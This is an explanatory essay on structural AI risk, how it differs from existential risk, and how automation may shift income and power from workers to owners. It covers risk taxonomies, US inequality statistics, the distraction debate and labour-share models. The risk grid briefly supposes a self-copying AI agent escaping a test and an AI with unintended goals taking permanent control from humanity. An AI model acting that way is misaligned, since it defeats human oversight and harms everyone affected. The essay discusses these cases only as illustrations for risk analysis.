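# Structural risks from AI: how they differ from existential risk and how they worsen inequality of wealth and power

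## What structural risk and existential risk mean

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm from how AI shapes incentives and power relations, and from how those incentives and relations shape AI in turn. Such harm can occur even when every system works and nobody makes a mistake, breaks a rule or intends harm. For example, each firm in an industry might replace its clerks with software because a firm that didn't would lose its customers. The clerks may end up poorer and the owners of the software richer.

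Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term describes how bad an outcome would be and how long it would last, not how it comes about. A danger can therefore be both structural and existential, but a rise in inequality that later governments could reverse would only be structural.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly those people would fare. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity could recover or find ways to cope. Existential risks are both global and terminal, which means they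 could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either. Such a regime could still be terminal for the people it persecuted. On this definition, a catastrophe is existential only if humanity can never recover from it.

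In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) tightened the definition of existential risk to refer to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development. The philosopher Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "premature" is needed because the universe will not support life forever, so humanity must die out at some point, and only an early end is a catastrophe. The 2013 paper also lists ways humanity could lose its potential without dying out. Humanity might stagnate permanently, for instance under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. It might also reach a very advanced stage of technology in a form that is hopelessly flawed, or reach a good form and then ruin it.

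To explain why permanence matters, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will give a small chance of permanent loss priority over a great deal of recoverable harm, which explains much of the friction between people who work on existential risk and people who work on inequality.

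The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Precipice* (2020), Ord added that economic or political systems might lock people into such a world. The concentration of wealth and power could become an existential risk if it led to this kind of lock-in.

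Catastrophic risk is a wider term with no agreed boundary. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord mentioned one threshold, which is a single disaster that kills at least 10% of everyone alive. The Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, may have reached that threshold. Ord does not count it as an existential threat because European civilisation did not collapse.

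The US Congress defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm civilisation worldwide or set it back. Bostrom and Ord would count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it could only be a global catastrophic one. Any argument that inequality of power might amount to an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the philosophers' wider definition.

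### Accident, misuse and the last step in the chain

In the 2010s, people working on AI policy mostly sorted AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described both categories and argued that they leave out a great deal.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. A typical case is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a flying bomb. Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes misuse more narrowly, as use for a malicious purpose.

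Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both views focus on the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies that follow are ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. This focus leaves out whatever made the harm likely, and with it many chances to intervene.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways before the First World War. Armies mobilised by train, and the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of 1914, this helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive and uncertain governments into a general war. The trains worked as intended, and moving troops by rail was not a misuse of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways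 mattered, so the example shows how a structural cause could work, but not how often one does.

They also offer a test for structural risk, which is to ask whether the risk would have changed much if one agent had behaved differently. The risk of misuse drops if the criminal has other motives or no access to the tool, and the risk of an accident drops if the engineer is more careful. A structural risk stays roughly the same. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. The clerks' case is clearly structural by this test, because if one firm refuses to automate, its rivals take its customers and its clerks lose their jobs anyway.

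Whether a risk counts as structural depends on which agent one considers. A risk that no single engineer or firm can change may be quite easy for a legislature to change, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts to change the pressures within a country. No authority has the same power between countries. Scholars also disagree about whether structural risk is a separate category from accident and misuse or a way of looking at all AI risks.

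### Two directions of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe split the structural perspective into two questions: how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment changes what people do with AI.

Their most developed example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works as long as each state can strike back after an attack. Better sensors and data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them first. A state that feared this would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if neither side used AI weapons. They leave open how plausible the scenario is.

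Their 2019 list also includes the two economic mechanisms that matter most for inequality. The first is monopolistic markets. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that a firm's output grows faster than its inputs, large companies gain an advantage that small ones can't match. The second is labour displacement. If AI makes it more attractive to use capital in place of workers, employers will do so. They also list the erosion of privacy, since AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell. The claims about monopoly and labour displacement depend on empirical conditions, and the essay offers no data for either claim.

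Structure can also affect AI, as a fatal crash in early 2018 shows. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed someone, and commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They were under two pressures that better software would not have removed: they worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors', and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

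The Uber case is less clear-cut than the railways. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved a life, so by the one-agent test the crash was not purely structural. It better supports the more modest claim Zwetsloot and Dafoe make, that career and market pressures raised the chance of an accident and that technical fixes alone would leave those pressures in place.

The same logic appears in military planning. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom they quote, expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. Each side can know a system is risky and still feel it has to build it. The two directions of influence can also reinforce each other. If AI makes a market look winner-take-all, a firm loses more by being careful, and the systems it rushes to release then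 shape the market for its competitors.

### How economists measure inequality

Income is what a household receives over a period, such as a year's wages, rent and dividends. Wealth, or net worth, is what it owns at one moment minus what it owes. Assets yield income and saved income becomes assets, but a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. A surgeon with student debts can have a high income and no wealth, and a retired farmer can have substantial wealth and little income.

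Economists also divide a country's income by source. The labour share is the part paid for work, and the capital share is the part paid to owners of assets. In the United States the labour share has recently fallen. The Gini coefficient instead measures how unequally income or wealth is distributed among people. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

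The Gini coefficient is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people in a group, divided by the number of people times their total income. For example, four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 60 have a total income of 120. The six gaps between them are 10, 20, 50, 10, 40 and 30, which add up to 160, so the Gini coefficient is 160 / (4 × 120), or about 0.33. If one person had all 120, the gaps would add up to 360 and the coefficient would be 0.75. The maximum for a group of *n* people is 1 − 1/*n*, which is very close to 1 in a country of millions.

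The same four people show how the labour share and the Gini coefficient are connected. Suppose the richest earns 30 from work and 30 from assets, and the others earn only wages. Labour then receives 90 of the 120, a share of 75%. If everyone's pay falls by a tenth and the lost 9 goes to the owner of the assets, the labour share drops to 67.5%, the incomes become 9, 18, 27 and 66, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.375. But if the four owned the assets equally, the same shift would lower the Gini coefficient slightly, from about 0.15 to 0.13. A falling labour share raises income inequality only to the extent that asset ownership is more concentrated than pay.

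Measured inequality also depends on how income is defined. The Census Bureau (2023) reported that US income inequality, by the Gini index, fell in 2022 for the first time since 2007, mainly because incomes in the middle and at the top had dropped. Its usual measure, described in *Income in the United States*, is income before tax, excluding benefits in kind. After taxes, inequality rose that year, partly because pandemic payments and a larger child tax credit had expired.

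### Present levels in the United States

The median US household had an income of $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The evidence on whether incomes are growing further apart is mixed. A household at the 90th percentile, richer than nine in ten others, had 10.01 times the after-tax income of a household at the 10th percentile in 2025. That is the widest gap in the 17 years for which such figures exist, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law Left Millions of Children out* (2026). The post argues strongly against a tax law, but the ratio comes from census data. Equitable Growth (2026), a research group, used separate official estimates for the same year, which show that income after inflation rose 1.5% for the poorest fifth of households and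 2.1% overall.

By contrast, *The surprising post-pandemic drop in income inequality* (Irwin, 2026) reports Federal Reserve survey data in which real median income rose 7% for middle earners and fell 6% for the top tenth between 2021 and 2024. This need not conflict with the earlier findings, since they cover different years. The median household in the top tenth is also at about the 95th percentile, so its income is a poor guide to the incomes of the richest 1%. Income gaps seem to have narrowed for a while after the pandemic and widened again in 2025.

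Wealth is far more concentrated. CBS News reported from Federal Reserve data that the top 1% of households held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989 and roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined. These shares would imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.6 if wealth were equal within the top 1%, the next 9% and the bottom 90%. Inequality within each group makes the true value higher. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three straight years of strong stock market gains.

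Four Federal Reserve series cover the year to early 2026, in dollars not adjusted for inflation: *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026), *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), *Financial Assets Held by the 99th to 99.9th Wealth Percentiles* (2026) and *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026).

| Households, by wealth | Measure | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
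| Top 0.1% | Net worth | $22.5 trillion | $25.1 trillion | +11.5% |
| Top 1% | Net worth | $49.8 trillion | $55.0 trillion | +10.5% |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | Financial assets | $23.2 trillion | $25.8 trillion | +10.9% |
| Bottom 50% | Financial assets | $3.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion | +7.1% |

The quarterly changes are partly estimates because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, its staff survey households only every three years, interpolate between surveys and forecast beyond the latest one. The levels are more certain. Per household, the 99th-to-99.9th percentile group held about 420 times as much in financial assets (such as shares, bonds and bank deposits, but not houses) as the bottom half did. The United States is thus much closer to the version of the four-person example in which one person owns the assets than to the one in which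 all four share them. If AI moves income from work to capital, most of that income will at first go to people who are already rich.

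## How risks are sorted by cause and by severity

When competition forces every firm to replace its clerks with AI, the harm is structural, but it could be mild or severe. The clerks might lose a few per cent of their pay, or a small group of owners might gain permanent control of the country.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify AI risks separately by cause and by severity. By cause, they divide the risks into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through economies and political systems without anyone intending the result. Their severity scale runs from harm to individuals, through catastrophes that humanity could recover from, to existential threats. "Structural", which means much the same as their term "systemic", describes a risk's cause, while "existential" describes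 its severity.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, compares AI to climate change and argues that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural. This argument assumes that a risk can be both structural and existential.

### Three causes and three severities

Combining the two questions gives a grid of nine cells. In the version below, "accident" replaces Grey and Segerie's narrower term "misalignment". "Limited" covers any harm short of a catastrophe, which can include harm to millions of people.

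| Cause | Limited | Catastrophic | Existential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | A self-driving car misreads the road and crashes | A self-copying software agent escapes from a test and cripples power and hospitals across the world | A system with goals nobody intended takes control from humanity for good |
| Misuse | A fraudster fakes a relative's voice to steal a family's savings | Terrorists use AI to design a germ that causes a deadly pandemic | A small group uses AI to set up a tyranny that nobody can ever remove |
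| Structure | Clerks lose pay because competing firms all automate | Better tracking of submarines undermines deterrence and a nuclear war follows | Rival firms and states hand decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back |

The grid does not indicate how likely each example is, and its rows overlap. The Uber crash of 2018, for example, was an accident with a partly structural cause. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several causes. They classify competitive races as a "risk amplifier", which makes every kind of risk more likely, rather than as one of their three causes. On that view, the competitive pressure behind the bottom row of the grid also increases the risks in the other two rows.

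Wealth inequality belongs in the bottom row and, for now, in the left-hand column, since governments can still tax and redistribute. Whether it could reach the middle column depends partly on how "catastrophic" is defined. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic once it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and they give mass unemployment as an example. Ord's threshold is a disaster that kills a tenth. If 800 million people lost their livelihoods but survived on charity, that would be a catastrophe by Grey and Segerie's definition but not by Ord's. Inequality would reach the right-hand column only if it became impossible to undo, which would probably require the owners to control the government as well.

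Power concentration is harder to classify because it can have at least two kinds of cause. The cause is structural when a company comes to dominate a market simply because its costs fall as it grows, and it is misuse when a ruler buys surveillance systems to crush opponents. Grey and Segerie classify both as systemic risk. The severity also varies, from a firm that overcharges its customers to a regime that lasts forever.

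The same plan can count as misuse or as an accident, depending on whether the person behind it keeps control of the AI. In a comment on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of AI and then loses control of it. Bensinger would call this an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome.

### Structure as a perspective or as a category

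In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure mainly as a perspective rather than a fixed category. Looking at a risk structurally means asking which incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. This question applies to a crash or a crime as well as to a market. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI's existential risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. They would instead ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

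They still think two types of risk are worth distinguishing. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or a researcher releasing a language model because careers reward publication, after which other people use it to produce misinformation. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, where the final harm need not involve AI at all. AI might make it easier to coordinate a very large company, and so lead to more monopolies. Inequality of wealth mostly fits the second type, because its harms, such as a family being unable to pay its rent, existed before AI, even if AI is a new cause of them.

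In a later comment under the post, Clarke doubted that the category was worth having. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three, so it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" structural. A commenter under the same post recommended a scale from law:

- intent, which is close to misuse;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
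- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

The legal scale has finer degrees of blame than "accident" and "misuse". An employer who replaces clerks with software only to cut costs still knows that they will lose their jobs, so this looks like oblique intent. But the scale measures one person's state of mind, so it can't be used to show that the clerks would have lost their jobs under any other employer too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the one-agent test to address this.

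Krueger objects to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who "should have known better", some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects fairly selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

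Part of the dispute is about what "accident" means. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems, which leaves open whether anyone foresaw the harm. Krueger accepted this as a useful simplification in that context but insisted that a known side effect is not an accident.

Several researchers defended the word "accident" in the comments. John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US president's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes from one that kills people because its operators wanted it to, which is the case newcomers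 tend to assume.

Rohin Shah objected to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point. The wording matters for inequality because a company that profits from a structural shift has a strong incentive to describe it as nobody's doing.

A structural explanation need not excuse anyone, though. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) study the 737 MAX, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle *Challenger*, and argue that the organisations building AI face the same structural pressures that preceded those disasters. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recounts that engineers at the firm that supplied *Challenger*'s rubber seals warned the day before the 1986 launch that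 the cold made it too dangerous. NASA officials objected, the firm's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Nobody intended the explosion, particular managers ignored a clear warning, and the pressure of the launch schedule helps to explain why. All three descriptions are true, which supports both Krueger's complaint about forcing a choice between two labels and Clarke's doubt about adding a third.

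Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, nevertheless defends structural risk as a distinct class and divides it into three parts. In the first, antecedent structural causes, an existing social arrangement leads to a more direct danger from AI. For example, software developers' strong norm of publishing their work could put an untested model into the hands of a hostile state. In the second, antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first. Kilian's main example is social media algorithms that polarise politics by steering users towards more extreme content, although Kilian mostly reports this as a widespread belief and does not test it.

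The third part consists of harmful feedback loops. Companies that fear their competitors release systems sooner, governments that fear each other spend more on AI, and this spending makes the companies race harder. Kilian adds that the urgency ties governments to the few firms with leading systems, which strengthens those firms further.

Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the drivers behind all three parts, at every level from the individual to the world. The framework is conceptual, and Kilian proposes simulations and scenario exercises to develop it but does not estimate the size of any of these effects. A single case can belong to more than one part, because two of them describe what comes first in a chain of causes and the third describes a chain that circles back on itself. Kilian calls the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and concedes that structural risk may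 be clearer as a perspective.

That concession brings Kilian close to Clarke and Whittlestone. Kilian usefully adds an emphasis on feedback loops, which a grid with one cause per row can't represent. If wealth buys political influence and influence protects wealth, a remedy aimed at only one may fail because the other restores it.

### Where large taxonomies put inequality and power

Official and academic lists of AI risks put the same harms in quite different categories. The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built from existing frameworks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They classify each risk by both its cause and the kind of harm.

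Two of the 24 kinds of harm deal directly with inequality. Entry 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Entry 6.2, "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", covers inequality from the widespread use of AI, for example through automation, worse jobs or exploitative dependence on employers. Entry 6.1 mainly concerns the people who gain and 6.2 those who lose, so both cover the same transfer of money when a firm replaces its clerks with AI and its owners keep the savings. Discrimination by AI systems is listed elsewhere, and competitive races have their own entry, 6.4.

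The causal classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intended, and whether they arose before or after the system's release. It has no category for structural causes. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and put the rest under "other" because the source was unclear or the risk arose from people and AI interacting.

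The scheme defines a risk as "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The clerks' lost jobs would probably be coded as human, intentional and after release, and a fraud using a faked voice would get the same three codes. The scheme therefore can't separate structural harms from harms that one person could have prevented.

Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not record how severe or how likely a risk is. More than three quarters of the documents discuss socioeconomic and environmental harms, but that share does not measure how bad those harms would be. The researchers have not yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

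*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) places concentrated power under malicious use, together with bioterrorism. That category fits a government or company that deliberately uses AI to entrench itself, but it fits less well when a market ends up with three suppliers because nobody else can afford the computers.

The phrase "systemic risk" adds to the confusion because it has two definitions. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, in their definition, result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The report therefore defines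 the term by the cause of the harm, while the Act defines it by the size. A pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help could be a systemic risk under the Act but would be malicious use in the report. A slow decline in clerks' wages would clearly be systemic in the report but only arguably so under the Act.

The contents of the category have also changed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the six systemic risks in the first edition of the assessment:

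- labour market risks;
- a global divide in AI research;
- market concentration and single points of failure;
- environmental harm;
- loss of privacy;
- copyright infringement.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned in its section on market concentration that a few large technology companies could gain a lot of power over how AI develops, and that a fault in one widely used model could spread through hospitals and banks. The first is a structural harm, and the second is an accident made worse by market structure.

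The 2026 edition has only two sections on systemic risk, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations panel. The labour section has a paragraph on inequality of income and wealth, but market concentration no longer has its own section. In a foreword, India's technology minister still lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects.

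### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some people who work on existential risk deliberately set aside inequality and similar problems. When a commenter raised the possibility of obedient AI controlled by people with bad aims, Krueger replied that researchers should focus squarely on human extinction. Krueger wrote that lesser wrongs easily become "too political" and make coordination harder.

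Critics have long worried that stories of superintelligence distract people from more pressing issues. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this concern, though they considered the stories important. The argument became much more prominent after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared warnings of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* the same year.

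Price replied to the editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price argued that wrongly dismissing a danger of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so those who want to set it aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Price saw no reason to choose between near and distant risks, because any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what is possible later.

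One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything if someone described a terrible enough outcome. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The rule is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide time and money, which Price acknowledged are finite, between extinction and inequality.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether people become distracted. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which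 read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, although only those in the third study gave all three ratings.

The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

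| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

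Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction claim, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, fits the claim but just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one of each kind. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so any real fall in perceived impact was probably no larger than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

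This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make American readers care less about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The most pressing concerns that Hoes and Gilardi report are ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results bear more directly on automation than on who owns AI or who governs with it. The contrast between "immediate" and "existential" also leaves out risks that are neither, such as a large but reversible rise in inequality in the 2030s.

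The experiments can't test the critics' other complaint, which is about funders, regulators and researchers, and the evidence on it is thin and mixed. The risk frameworks in the MIT repository mention socioeconomic harms about as widely as they mention the safety of AI systems, so specialists have not forgotten them. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report kept its section on loss of control and dropped the one on market concentration. The stated reason was to avoid duplicating other assessments, and a single document can't establish a trend. Figures on grants, staff and legislative time would be a better test.

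## How automation moves income from workers to owners

When a firm replaces its clerks with software, part of the money it used to spend on their wages goes to the software supplier, some may go to customers through lower prices, and the firm's owners keep the rest. Whether workers as a whole end up poorer depends on how much more the economy produces and on what work the clerks find next.

### Tasks, output and wages

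The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. When automation moves tasks from people to machines, this displacement lowers wages because the same number of workers compete for fewer tasks. But automation also raises productivity, which pushes wages up because a richer economy spends more on everything, including the tasks that people still do.

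Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each accounting for 1% of all spending, and workers do 60 of them. The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is then 60%. If machines take over six of the workers' tasks, it drops to 54%. The average wage is the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers. If output rises by 5%, the wage falls by 5.5%, since 0.54 × 1.05 / 0.60 is 0.945. If output rises by 20%, the wage rises by 8%. The wage stays the same if output rises by about 11%. The labour share is 54% in all these cases, so owners gain relative to workers even when wages rise.

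Automation that barely raises output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology, is the worst kind for workers. An example would be an automated phone line that costs slightly less than a receptionist and works no better.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a model to show why firms still have good reason to adopt such technology. In the model, a firm gains from automating through both extra output and savings on wages. The extra output makes the economy richer, but the savings on wages are money that workers lose. A firm can therefore profit from software that adds almost nothing to output.

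Bayraktar compares two scenarios. In the bad one, firms settle at an automation level of about one half on the model's scale. The model's formulas then imply that productivity is about 9% higher and low-skilled people do 80% less paid work. Once the economy has adjusted, households consume less than they would without automation. In the good scenario, productivity gains are larger, more people own the machines, and consumption rises. Consumption also rises substantially if automation helps people move into skilled jobs instead of pushing them out. Bayraktar uses rough indicators to place the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. The bad scenario is a stress test with chosen numbers, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

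The worry that automation hurts workers is about two centuries old. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recounts that the economist David Ricardo dismissed it before Parliament in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821, writing that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to workers. Krugman calls what Ricardo had in mind capital-biased technological change, which reduces demand for labour and increases demand for capital. If the bias is strong enough, wages can fall while output grows. Economists still dispute whether this happened in Ricardo's Britain, partly because the data are limited. By June 2026, Krugman had become somewhat less pessimistic about AI, or at least more sceptical of the extreme scenarios.

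Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with programming, and these tasks are the main counterforce to displacement. In the example where output rose by 5%, the wage fell by 5.5%. If new tasks then bring the workers' share of spending back to 60%, the wage ends up 5% above where it started. The US labour share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until the early 2000s. Firms automated a great deal in those decades, so new tasks probably made up for most of the displacement.

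Advanced AI could weaken this counterforce by learning the new tasks as fast as people do, but there was little sign of that on a large scale by late 2026. That November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and pointed to evidence that it was adding jobs, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors.

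### How easily capital replaces labour

Automation changes which tasks machines can do. Owners can also accumulate more capital, such as machines, buildings and software, without any such change. The effect of this accumulation on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily producers replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, producers increase capital per worker by 2% when *s* is 2, but by only 0.5% when *s* is 0.5.

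Economists often assume that *s* is constant and that competition makes employers pay workers and owners of capital what each adds to output. The ratio of the two incomes is then:

capital income / labour income = (*a* / (1 − *a*)) × (*K* / *L*)^((*s* − 1) / *s*)

*K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how heavily production relies on capital. When *s* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the capital share grows as capital per worker grows. When *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the capital share shrinks as capital per worker grows. When *s* is 1, capital per worker doesn't affect the shares.

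Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.667, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. With *s* = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio drops to 0.067 and the capital share to about 6%. With *s* = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio grows by a factor of √10 to 2.11, and the capital share rises to about 68%. The table gives the other results of this calculation as multiples of their starting values.

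| *s* | Output per worker | Return on each unit of capital | Average wage | Capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | × 1.56 | × 0.02 | × 2.44 | 6% |
| 1 | × 2.51 | × 0.25 | × 2.51 | 40% |
| 2 | × 3.48 | × 0.59 | × 1.86 | 68% |
| Infinite | × 4.60 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | 87% |

The first row is like giving every digger ten shovels. The extra shovels are nearly useless, and the return on each shovel falls so much that the owners earn less in total than before. With *s* = 2, the return on each machine falls by only 41%, so owners with ten times as many machines earn more in total.

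Wages rise in the first three rows, even though the labour share falls from 60% to 32% in the third. More capital makes workers more productive unless it is a perfect substitute for them, as in the last row, where wages stay the same. For wages to fall, technology has to change as well, for instance through automation that raises *a*. A falling labour share therefore does not by itself show that workers have become poorer.

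Before advanced AI, most estimates of *s* were below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States and estimated a long-run value for the whole economy of between 0.45 and 0.87. With values in that range, the tenfold increase in capital would reduce the capital share from 40% to between 4% and 32%. But the US capital share has risen since 2000, even as capital per worker has grown, so something other than accumulation must explain the rise. Machines may have taken over more tasks, or firms may have gained the power to charge above competitive prices, which the formula does not allow for.

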